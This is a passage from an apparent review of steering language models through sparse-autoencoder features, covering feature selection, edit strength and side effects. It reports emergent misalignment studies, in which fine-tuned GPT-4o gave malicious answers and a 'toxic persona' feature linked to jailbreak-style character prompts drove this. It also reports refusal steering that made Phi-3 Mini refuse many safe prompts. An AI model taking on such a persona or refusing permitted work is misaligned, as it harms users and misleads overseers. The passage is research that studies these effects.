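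The edit's effect matched the feature's name, as it did for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature. This was good evidence that the name described the feature's influence as well as its activity. Anthropic called the edit "precise" and "surgical", which is accurate in that it changed a single direction in a single layer. Its effects were broad, however, and the model mentioned the bridge in replies to most questions, whether or not it was relevant. The edit also set the feature to 10 times its observed maximum, far outside its natural range, so the demonstration is weak evidence about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

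## How researchers choose the component to edit

Finding the right feature is harder than editing it. Testing every feature in a dictionary of 131,072 on 20 prompts would take 2.6 million generated replies, at only one layer and one strength. Researchers therefore narrow the candidates with measurements that take less compute. Some record when a feature is active, and others estimate its effect on the output. The difference matters because a feature that detects a concept well may do little to make the model produce it, as SAEScientist-Bench showed.

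### Labels and activating texts

Researchers usually pick a feature whose label matches the behaviour they want, then check it by steering at one typical strength. The label is based on the texts that activate the feature most. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this check is too narrow. Their steering grid varies both the strength of the edit and its target, which can be one feature, several features together or a random direction, while the usual check covers only one cell of the grid.

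Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The feature is most active on replies in which the model denies having thoughts or emotions, so it is labeled "AI self-disclaimer". They added the feature's direction at several strengths while the model answered eight questions about itself, 12 times each. If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should have produced at least as many disclaimers as before.

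| Amount of the direction added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

*Disclaimers in Qwen3-1.7B at five steering strengths. The typical activation at this layer has a length of about 1,577.*

At +500 the model often replaced the disclaimer with musings on the nature of thought. Part of the drop in disclaimers reflects damage to the text, since only 12 of the 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without the edit. A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, and the text remained about as varied as before. Subtracting 200 units of its direction cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies, as the label would predict. But it also raised the share of replies in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, which the label did not suggest.

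These examples show that a label can miss part of what a feature does, but they don't show how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind. They attribute this to the model's text breaking down at the steering strengths where its style changes.

The grid also showed an effect that testing features one at a time would have missed. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced some replies that kept the layout of a recipe with meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of about the same size. It never happened in 360 replies with other sets of three features, although those edits often damaged the text in other ways.

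Instead of reading labels, researchers often score every feature by how closely its activation tracks the behaviour, then steer with the few that score highest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. One reason is that an SAE may split one concept across several similar features, some of which score too low to be selected even though they steer about as well. The paper therefore proposes adding these neighbouring features to the selection.

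### Can AI agents find the right feature?

The agents in SAEScientist-Bench searched for features by writing their own test texts, up to 64 per request, and checking which features were most active on them or how strongly particular candidates responded. Even Grok 4.6, whose features steered best, scored 31.47, just over half the experts' score.

Well-chosen texts can rule out a bad candidate. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about the animal. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54, concluded that it detected the letters "cat", and rejected it. Agents also misread their own measurements. In the search for a Portuguese feature, the same agent submitted one even though it was more active on an English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original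 (3.81). Steering with it produced no Portuguese.

Even when read correctly, activations can be a poor guide to how well a feature steers. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a Portuguese feature that was active on the right texts but only weakly, which gave it a rank score of 3.97 out of a possible 200. Yet it steered slightly better than the experts' choice, scoring 88.8 against 85.0. Tan and colleagues' results don't show how much better the agents would do if they could try out edits before submitting.

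### Effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly promote something in the output. For each feature, they multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, after the model's usual final normalization, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. Call this list $L$. Let $T$ be the set of tokens on which the feature is most active across a sample of sentences. The input score is the share of those tokens that also appear in the list:

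$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", once as usual and once with the feature turned up strongly. In each run, let $r$ be the rank of the best-placed token from $L$ among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, and let $p$ be its probability. Then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{unedited}}$$

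In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the first factor is 0.996 even for a token ranked 1,000th, so the output score is close to the rise in probability of the feature's most favoured token. Without the edit, that probability is near zero on a neutral prompt, so one run per feature is enough in practice.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. One, at layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Turning it up moderately had no useful effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The other, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Few features score high on both measures. In the first half of the network, input scores tend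 to be high and output scores close to zero, while in the last third it is the other way round.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score as a filter on AxBench, a steering benchmark introduced by Wu and colleagues (2025). An AI judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a gain of 86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). The "2–3x" in the abstract is relative to the lower scores that AxBench originally published, 0.191 and 0.140, which Arad and colleagues did not reproduce.

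The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter. It is useful to someone who can choose among features, but not to someone who needs a particular concept whose only feature scores badly. The score depends on a single next token, so it is better suited to features that promote certain words than to those that change tone or reasoning.

### Do more interpretable features steer better?

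Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether choosing an SAE with clearer features leads to better steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having an AI judge write a description of each feature from examples, then use it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with AxBench's score.

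Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was absent among those with 520 or more active features per token.

Wang and colleagues also propose their own way of selecting features, which measures how much turning a feature up changes the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they settled on, with $p_{\max}$ as the probability of the most likely token, the measure is

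$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\max}^{\text{edited}} + \ln p_{\max}^{\text{unedited}}$$

If an edit raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is about −1.39. Researchers look for features that cause large changes in either direction, regardless of the token. Unlike the output score, $\Delta C$ can be computed without a list of tokens that the feature should promote.

| Selection method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
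|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

*Average steering scores, out of 2, in the experiments of Wang, Hu and colleagues.*

The paper reports that the new method has a 52.52% advantage over the output score, but this figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The improvements over the output score itself, according to the table, are 41%, 37% and 13%. The new method did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. Some of its advantage may come from the procedure, which steers with several groups of features and keeps the best group for each SAE.

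After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. This evidence is limited because the interpretability score was still based on a random sample of each SAE's features, while the steering score was based only on the selected ones. Both correlations were also calculated across whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE steers better. But they are evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score alone.

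### Attribution scores

Measuring effects directly requires at least one run of the model per component. Attribution scores estimate each component's effect without a separate run for each, usually from gradients. The gradient of an output measure $m$, such as a logit difference, gives the rate at which $m$ changes as each internal number changes. A single backward pass, which works back through the network from the output, computes all these rates.

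For a component with activation $v$, let $m'(a)$ be this rate when the component has the value $a$. The simplest score is activation times gradient:

$$m(v) - m(0) \approx v \, m'(v)$$

The left side is the exact effect of the component compared with setting it to zero. For a learned feature $f$ in the residual stream, the rate is $d_f \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the layer's activation. Researchers can therefore use one gradient vector to score every feature in the dictionary. If they have a pair of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", they replace the first $v$ on the right with the difference between the component's activations on the two inputs.

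The estimate treats the network as if it were a straight line near the current activation. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with the component until the component reaches 2 and then stays level. At an activation of 5 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although ablating the component would lower $m$ by 2. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the rate over the whole path from zero:

$$v \int_0^1 m'(\alpha v)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{v}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} m'\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\,v\right)$$

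In the example, the rate is 1 for two fifths of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.4. The score is 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is correct. The method requires a separate backward pass for each of the $n$ steps, and a small $n$ can make the result imprecise.

Jafari et al. and Arora et al. developed relevance patching (RelP) at about the same time. It needs only one backward pass. RelP multiplies the activation by a gradient from a simplified copy of the network. The copy gives the same output on the given input, but its backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scaling factors used in normalization. Llama 3's MLP blocks use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$, and RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed. At $x = -2$, the function equals −0.24. Multiplying the activation by the ordinary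 gradient gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign, while RelP gives −0.24.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two computed quantities. If the quantities are 3 and 4, multiplying each activation by its gradient gives each one credit for the full product of 12, for a total of 24. Halving the gradient gives each one a credit of 6, so the credits add up to the actual output of 12.

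Arora and colleagues found that RelP with one backward pass gave better results than integrated gradients with 10 in almost all their comparisons. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough to reproduce the model's preferences almost perfectly in the unsimplified network. RelP did not do better on SAEs trained on the residual stream, so the best attribution method may depend on the type of component.

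Attribution with a zero baseline gives a score of zero to any component that is at zero on the chosen inputs, even if switching it on would produce the behaviour the researcher wants. Researchers who use this method for steering must therefore include inputs where the behaviour already occurs.

### Filtering first and steering second

Researchers can also filter components with a score that takes little compute, then run a more demanding test on those that remain. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* to control a model's reasoning strategy, such as backtracking or checking its answer. They first keep only features that raise the logits of words typical of the strategy, which removes more than 99% of the dictionary. They then rank the remaining features by how well each one controls the model. The method was over 15%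 more effective at controlling the strategy than existing methods, and using it to redirect faulty reasoning raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

A filter based on keywords won't work for a behaviour that has no typical vocabulary, such as answering correctly. *CorrSteer* (2025) instead correlates each feature with success. The model answers a set of questions, and for each feature $i$ the method records $z_i$, the feature's highest activation on the tokens the model generated, and $y$, the outcome. It then computes

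$$r_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(z_i)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

The main variant takes the feature with the highest correlation at each layer and adds its direction, multiplied by the feature's average activation on successful answers. This raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2% to 55.5%.

A feature that correlates with success doesn't necessarily help. In a test of social bias, researchers discarded 18 of the 25 features chosen for Gemma after a further round of checks on separate questions, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.0%. The page also reports a control in which editing randomly chosen features gave an MMLU accuracy of 6.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so those edits probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. The control shows that editing random features can do harm, but it is weaker evidence about whether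 the chosen features carry relevant knowledge.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Sometimes researchers know that training changed a model's behaviour but not which components were involved. One approach, model diffing, compares the same features before and after the change. The fullest example is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) on insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The OpenAI team also produced the effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

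One team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. On 44 test prompts, they measured each feature's average activation in the original model and in nine misaligned versions, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. For the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and ended up with ten features.

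All ten features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers when turned up, and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions when turned down. The strongest ranked tenth by increase in activation. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a new character, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the model answer like a comically evil character. Several of the others concern sarcasm or satire. The increase in activation helped narrow down the candidates but poorly predicted which features would have the largest effect. The tenth strongest feature ranked only 573rd by that measure, so a shorter first list would have missed it.

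The choice of feature also affected the kind of misbehaviour. Turning up the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature could produce factual errors. None of the ten features alone matched any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

A separate test suggests why fine-tuning would activate the toxic persona feature. When researchers turned up the feature in the original model, without fine-tuning, the model became better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all of the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice therefore rewards activating the feature. The feature also gave early warning of misalignment, because its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when between 25% and 75% of the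 examples were bad.

Steering in both directions makes this stronger evidence than a difference in activation alone. Still, the team picked the ten best of 1,000 features using the same prompts they used to measure the effect, which tends to exaggerate its size. The features worked across several misaligned models, which eases this concern somewhat. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also acknowledge that the task was relatively easy, because they already knew the bad behaviour, had prompts that revealed it and were studying a short, narrow round of training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features still came in the top 100, but two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000.

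Later work has varied the first step. OpenAI also chose features by attribution and found many that could steer models towards or away from misalignment, with labels such as "hacker" and "immoral". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies model diffing to openly available models and takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each subject area. The researchers then pick features by hand from their written explanations, which has the same weakness as choosing by label.

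Features whose activation fell during fine-tuning can also be useful to edit. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, turning some of these back up made misaligned models behave well again, but turning the same features down in the original model often did little to misalign it. Testing features only by turning them down in the original model would therefore have missed many of the best ones for repairing the misaligned versions.

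## How strong an edit should be and what else it changes

An edit has to be strong enough to change the model's output, but not so strong that the model repeats itself or loses abilities unrelated to the edited component. The range of strengths that works differs by feature, layer and prompt.

The strength of an edit should be judged relative to the length of the activations it changes, which differs greatly between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average lengths of 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in a Llama model, at the layers they edited. Adding ten units of a direction therefore amounts to nearly 30% of the average activation length in the Llama model but only about 1% in Gemma. Lengths also vary within a conversation. In Qwen3-1.7B, activations were only about half as long during the reply as on the prompt, so a fixed edit is almost twice as large relative to the activations during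 the reply.

### Why the effect rises and then collapses

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the pattern with a simplified language model in which the logits depend linearly on the edited activation. Suppose that adding one unit of a direction raises the logit of token $t$ by $s_t$, and that the token's probability without the edit is $p_t$. At strength $\alpha$ the probability becomes

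$$p_t(\alpha) = \frac{p_t\, e^{\alpha s_t}}{\sum_u p_u\, e^{\alpha s_u}}$$

As an edit gets stronger, a token becomes more likely as long as its $s_t$ is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But strengthening the edit also shifts probability towards tokens with high $s_t$, which raises that average. Eventually only the token with the highest $s_t$ is above the average, and every other token loses probability.

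Suppose a model is about to name a drink and gives "beer" a probability of 90%, "coffee" 9% and "espresso" 1%. Steering with a coffee direction raises their logits by 0, 1 and 2, respectively, for each unit of strength. At a strength of 2, "coffee" rises to 32% and "espresso" to 26%, which is roughly what the researcher wanted. At a strength of 5, "coffee" falls to 6% and "espresso" reaches 94%, so the model is still on topic but can hardly produce any other word.

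Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of tokens that belong to it. This leaves a range of strengths in which the concept becomes more likely while several words remain plausible. The peaks also depend on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another. The proof relies on strong assumptions, such as that every token belongs to exactly one concept, and it covers directions computed from average activations, not learned features. Nevertheless, experiments on eleven language models showed the predicted patterns.

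### Anthropic's 2024 evaluation

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the usable range. It was published five months after the Golden Gate demonstration and used the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, were similar. If these strengths are on the same scale as the Golden Gate demonstration's factor of 10, the demonstration was well outside the usable range.

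Within that range, many features had effects that matched their labels. Raising the feature for an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5 increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50%. Setting a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the model's score for age bias by 17% and for disability bias by 7%, without reducing its accuracy on the same test.

Other effects were harder to predict. Steering with the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. These side effects occurred even within the range of edit strengths that preserved MMLU accuracy.

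The numbers are noisy because Anthropic estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. The 29 features are also a tiny share of the millions in the dictionary. The hook edited the user's question as well as the model's answer, which may have changed how the model understood the question.

### How the window moves with the feature and the layer

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat Anthropic's main steering experiments. They also criticize the 2024 evaluation. A test of general knowledge can show that an edit does no harm, but a feature with no effect would pass it at every strength. To find a usable range, researchers must also measure the strength at which the intended effect begins.

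Their main example is a feature at layer 18 that responds to mentions of coffee. Without the edit, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With a coefficient of 2, the completion was coffee, followed by a description of how the speaker drinks it. With a coefficient of −2, the ending of a sentence about a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural", followed by claims about vitamins.

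Other features responded less predictably. With a layer 15 feature about coffee's effects on health, the model produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, but at 6 its first choice was a cup of hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. Some features had no visible influence below 10. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to cause chaotic output in early layers and had little influence in late ones. These observations come from a small number of prompts, but they show that no single coefficient suits every feature.

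In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the lower end of the window more systematically. For each of several hundred refusal-related features, they tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 to find the smallest one that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts about unsafe topics.

| Model and layer | Depth in the network | Features that never reached the threshold | Median strength needed by the rest |
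|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 | 5 |

*Strength needed to raise refusals by 10 points, from Khan and colleagues. The dictionaries for the two Gemma models have about 16,000 features.*

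In both Gemma models, more features failed to reach the threshold at the deeper layer, which fits Ronge and colleagues' impression of late layers. At layer 24 of the smaller model, so much of the text broke down that Khan and colleagues left the layer out of their main analysis. The exact strengths are less reliable. The keyword test detected only 57.5% of refusals, so the true thresholds are probably lower. The strengths are also surprisingly small for Gemma 2 2B, since 3 units is under 1% of the activation length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in that model. Their scale should therefore be checked before they are used in another set-up.

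Researchers often set the strength near the point where the output starts to suffer. Fang and colleagues, who steer reasoning strategies, start at 15 on each validation example and reduce the strength by one until the model stops repeating itself. They then use the average of the resulting strengths. This method finds the upper end of the window, so the objection to Anthropic's evaluation also applies here unless a separate test confirms the effect.

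### What it costs to make a model refuse more

The range of edit strengths that works may also be too narrow to be of much use. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They found candidate features in one response, in which the model refused to write a manual on making Molotov cocktails. They then tested which features increased refusals, chose the strongest and clamped it to 10 or 12, keeping the reconstruction error.

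| Measure | No edit | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

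*Effects of one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, from O'Brien and colleagues. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised requests.*

The feature clearly affects refusal, but the edit did not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the gain in safety came from refusing more of both kinds of request. Without the edit, the model refused unsafe prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. That difference fell to 50 points at a clamp value of 10 and to 28 points at 12.

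The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer them. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its benchmark answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. To see whether the damage was specific to refusal, they also strengthened a feature for Western philosophy. The losses were as large as those from steering refusal, or larger, and the model stated that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B similarly lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%, while raising refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%.

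The choice of layer may be part of the reason. O'Brien and colleagues edited Phi-3 Mini after its sixth layer, where their SAE had the lowest training loss, and Ronge and colleagues saw the most chaotic behaviour in early layers. The SAE for Phi-3 Mini was also fairly small, with 24,576 features. One way to limit the damage is to steer only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as possibly harmful, so that the unedited model answers ordinary questions.

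### Measuring side effects through other features

Goyal and Daumé argue that an evaluation of side effects should cover general abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those behaviours hold up on unfamiliar kinds of input. O'Brien and colleagues' benchmarks cover the first, and their safe prompts cover the second. Each test needs its own set of questions, and an edit can still change a model in ways that none of the tests cover.

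Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use the SAE itself as a broader instrument. They let the model write many short texts with and without the edit, run all the texts back through the model as far as the SAE's layer, and average each feature's activation over all tokens. The effect of the edit is a list with one entry per feature:

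$$y = \text{mean}_{\text{steered}}\,[z] - \text{mean}_{\text{unsteered}}\,[z]$$

They did this for all 16,384 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, using 896 texts of 32 tokens each. To make the edits comparable, they set each edit's strength so that the model's cross-entropy loss rose by 0.5 nats, meaning the probability of the correct next token fell by about 39% on average.

One feature responds to the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it raised features for the digits of years, such as the third digit in "2015", rather than producing more months. This makes sense, since a year often follows a date. The largest change was in a feature with no recognizable meaning that is active on 45% of tokens. It rose by 4.58, more than three times as much as any other. Chalnev and colleagues picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often such effects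 occur.

They then used the measurements to design better edits. From 50,000 steering vectors and their measured effects, they trained a linear formula, $\hat{y} = xM + b$, that predicts the effects of any vector $x$. To promote feature $j$, they add the direction

$$\frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

scaled to length one. The first term is the direction that the formula predicts will raise feature $j$ the most. The second removes a direction associated with $b$, the changes that the formula predicts for every vector.

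An AI judge scored the steered texts from 0 to 1 for coverage of the intended topic and for coherence, and Chalnev and colleagues multiplied the two scores. At the best strength for each of nine topics, the targeted directions averaged 0.360, compared with 0.129 for ordinary decoder directions and 0.217 for differences between average activations. Unedited text scored only 0.64 for coherence, so even a method that always covered the topic would probably not have come close to 1. The gap between the targeted and decoder directions was largest for London, where they scored 0.538 and 0.006. Some failures of feature steering therefore come from the decoder direction, and a different direction can promote the same feature with less damage.

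### Predicting side effects before the edit

Measuring every feature this way takes millions of generated texts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests whether properties known in advance can identify the features that will steer cleanly. It covers 300 features in each of four models and defines a clean edit by two measures.

The first is stability. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's logits when a feature's direction is added in context $i$, and let $\bar{\Delta}$ be the average change over $n$ contexts. Stability is

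$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})\right|$$

The first measure equals 1 if the edit always moves the logits along the same line and is near 0 if the changes have little in common. The second measure, collateral spread, is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

Duan predicted both from information such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours, which other features are usually active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the logits through the unembedding matrix. When features were ranked by how many later features they would disturb, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

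A harder test was to steer in new contexts with unfamiliar features predicted to be clean or messy. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean did better on both measures, with a stability of 0.61 against 0.54 and a collateral spread of 3.5 against 4.0. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on stability. In Llama 3.1 8B they were better only on collateral spread, at 0.21 against 0.28, and in Gemma 2 2B their advantage in collateral spread was very small, at 0.43 against 0.45.

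The most informative property also differed between models, so each model needs its own predictor, trained on features already used for steering. The edits were also weak. Duan added one copy of each direction to the last token only, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used up to 400 units in Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral spread had already faded at a strength of 2. It is therefore uncertain whether the predictions hold at the strengths people use to change a model's behaviour.

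Khan and colleagues found that features whose decoder directions have many close neighbours generally need less steering strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They attribute this to a push along one direction also pushing along similar directions, which helps if those features promote the same behaviour. But in GPT-2 small, Duan found that features with crowded directions disturb more features at later layers, with a correlation of 0.47. The features that are easiest to steer with may therefore have the widest side effects. This is a conjecture, because neither study measured both required strength and side effects on the same features.

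### When are two edits equally strong?

Strength also matters when researchers compare two edits. One edit may have a larger effect because its direction is better or only because it is stronger. Researchers therefore rescale the edits to equal strength first, but "equal strength" can mean equal length or an equal effect on the model's output. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can change the result of the comparison.

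They used interchanges on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They copied 12 features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, and counted a transfer as successful if the model then preferred the other verb form. The reference edit used the feature activations from the SAE's encoder. The alternative used the same features and decoder directions, but with activations refitted to reconstruct the layer at least as well. The two edits therefore differed only in how much of each direction they added.

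Let $v_E$ be the full set of changes that the reference edit makes across token positions, and $v_A$ the same for the alternative. Length matching multiplies the alternative by

$$\alpha = \frac{\|v_E\|}{\|v_A\|}$$

KL matching instead searches for the value of $\alpha$ at which both edits move the next-token probabilities equally far from those of the unedited model:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\alpha v_A}) = \text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{v_E})$$

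The reference edit produced 175 successful transfers on 304 new inputs. The alternative edit lost 11 of those transfers after length matching and none after KL matching.

| Rescaling of the alternative edit | Average gap from the reference effect (logits) | Transfers lost | Transfers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 3 | 9 |
| Equal total length | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| Equal length at each token position | 0.134 | 10 | 2 |
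| Equal KL divergence | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal KL divergence, ignoring the two verbs | 0.029 | 2 | 0 |

*How closely the alternative edit reproduced the reference edit on 304 inputs, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Length matching left 12 disagreements with the reference, the same number as without rescaling. This is because an edit's effect depends on how sensitive the later layers are to each direction and token position, which its length doesn't measure.

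The lost transfers tend to fail by a small margin. In one example, with the nouns "schoolgirl" and "iceberg", the logit difference between "is" and "are" was 4.923 before the edit. The reference edit lowered it to −0.233, making "are" slightly more likely than "is". The alternative reached 0.034 with length matching, which counts as a failure, and −0.211 with KL matching, which counts as a success. Both versions brought the logit difference close to zero, so reporting only success or failure would exaggerate the gap between them.

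KL matching has an advantage in this comparison because the distribution it matches includes the two verbs. But when Zhang and colleagues left both verbs out of the calculation, the average gap was still only 0.029. The result does not hold for every task. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, matching the length at each token position gave the smallest gap, 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching. On those inputs, the two edits pointed in nearly the same direction, but their length was distributed differently over the sentence.

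KL matching also requires running the model repeatedly on the input being evaluated, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it for diagnosing differences between edits rather than for choosing a strength in advance. They also tested a single preset multiplier on a different set of alternative edits in Gemma 2 9B. It reduced the average gap only from 0.876 to 0.704 and made the match worse on 216 of 346 inputs, while a separate multiplier for each input reduced the average gap to 0.046.

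## How component steering compares with prompting and training

A user can change what a model writes by asking in the prompt, and a developer can change it by training the model. Both methods are far more common than editing components, so component steering has to compete with them to be useful for control. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, the benchmark that most later comparisons use.

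### The AxBench task and its score

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its replies. The main version uses lists of 500 concepts taken from the automatically written labels of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, so every concept has a learned feature that supposedly represents it. Methods that need training data get 144 examples per concept. The steered model answers ten everyday instructions unrelated to the concept. Wu and colleagues use five to choose the best steering strength for that concept and the other five to score the method.

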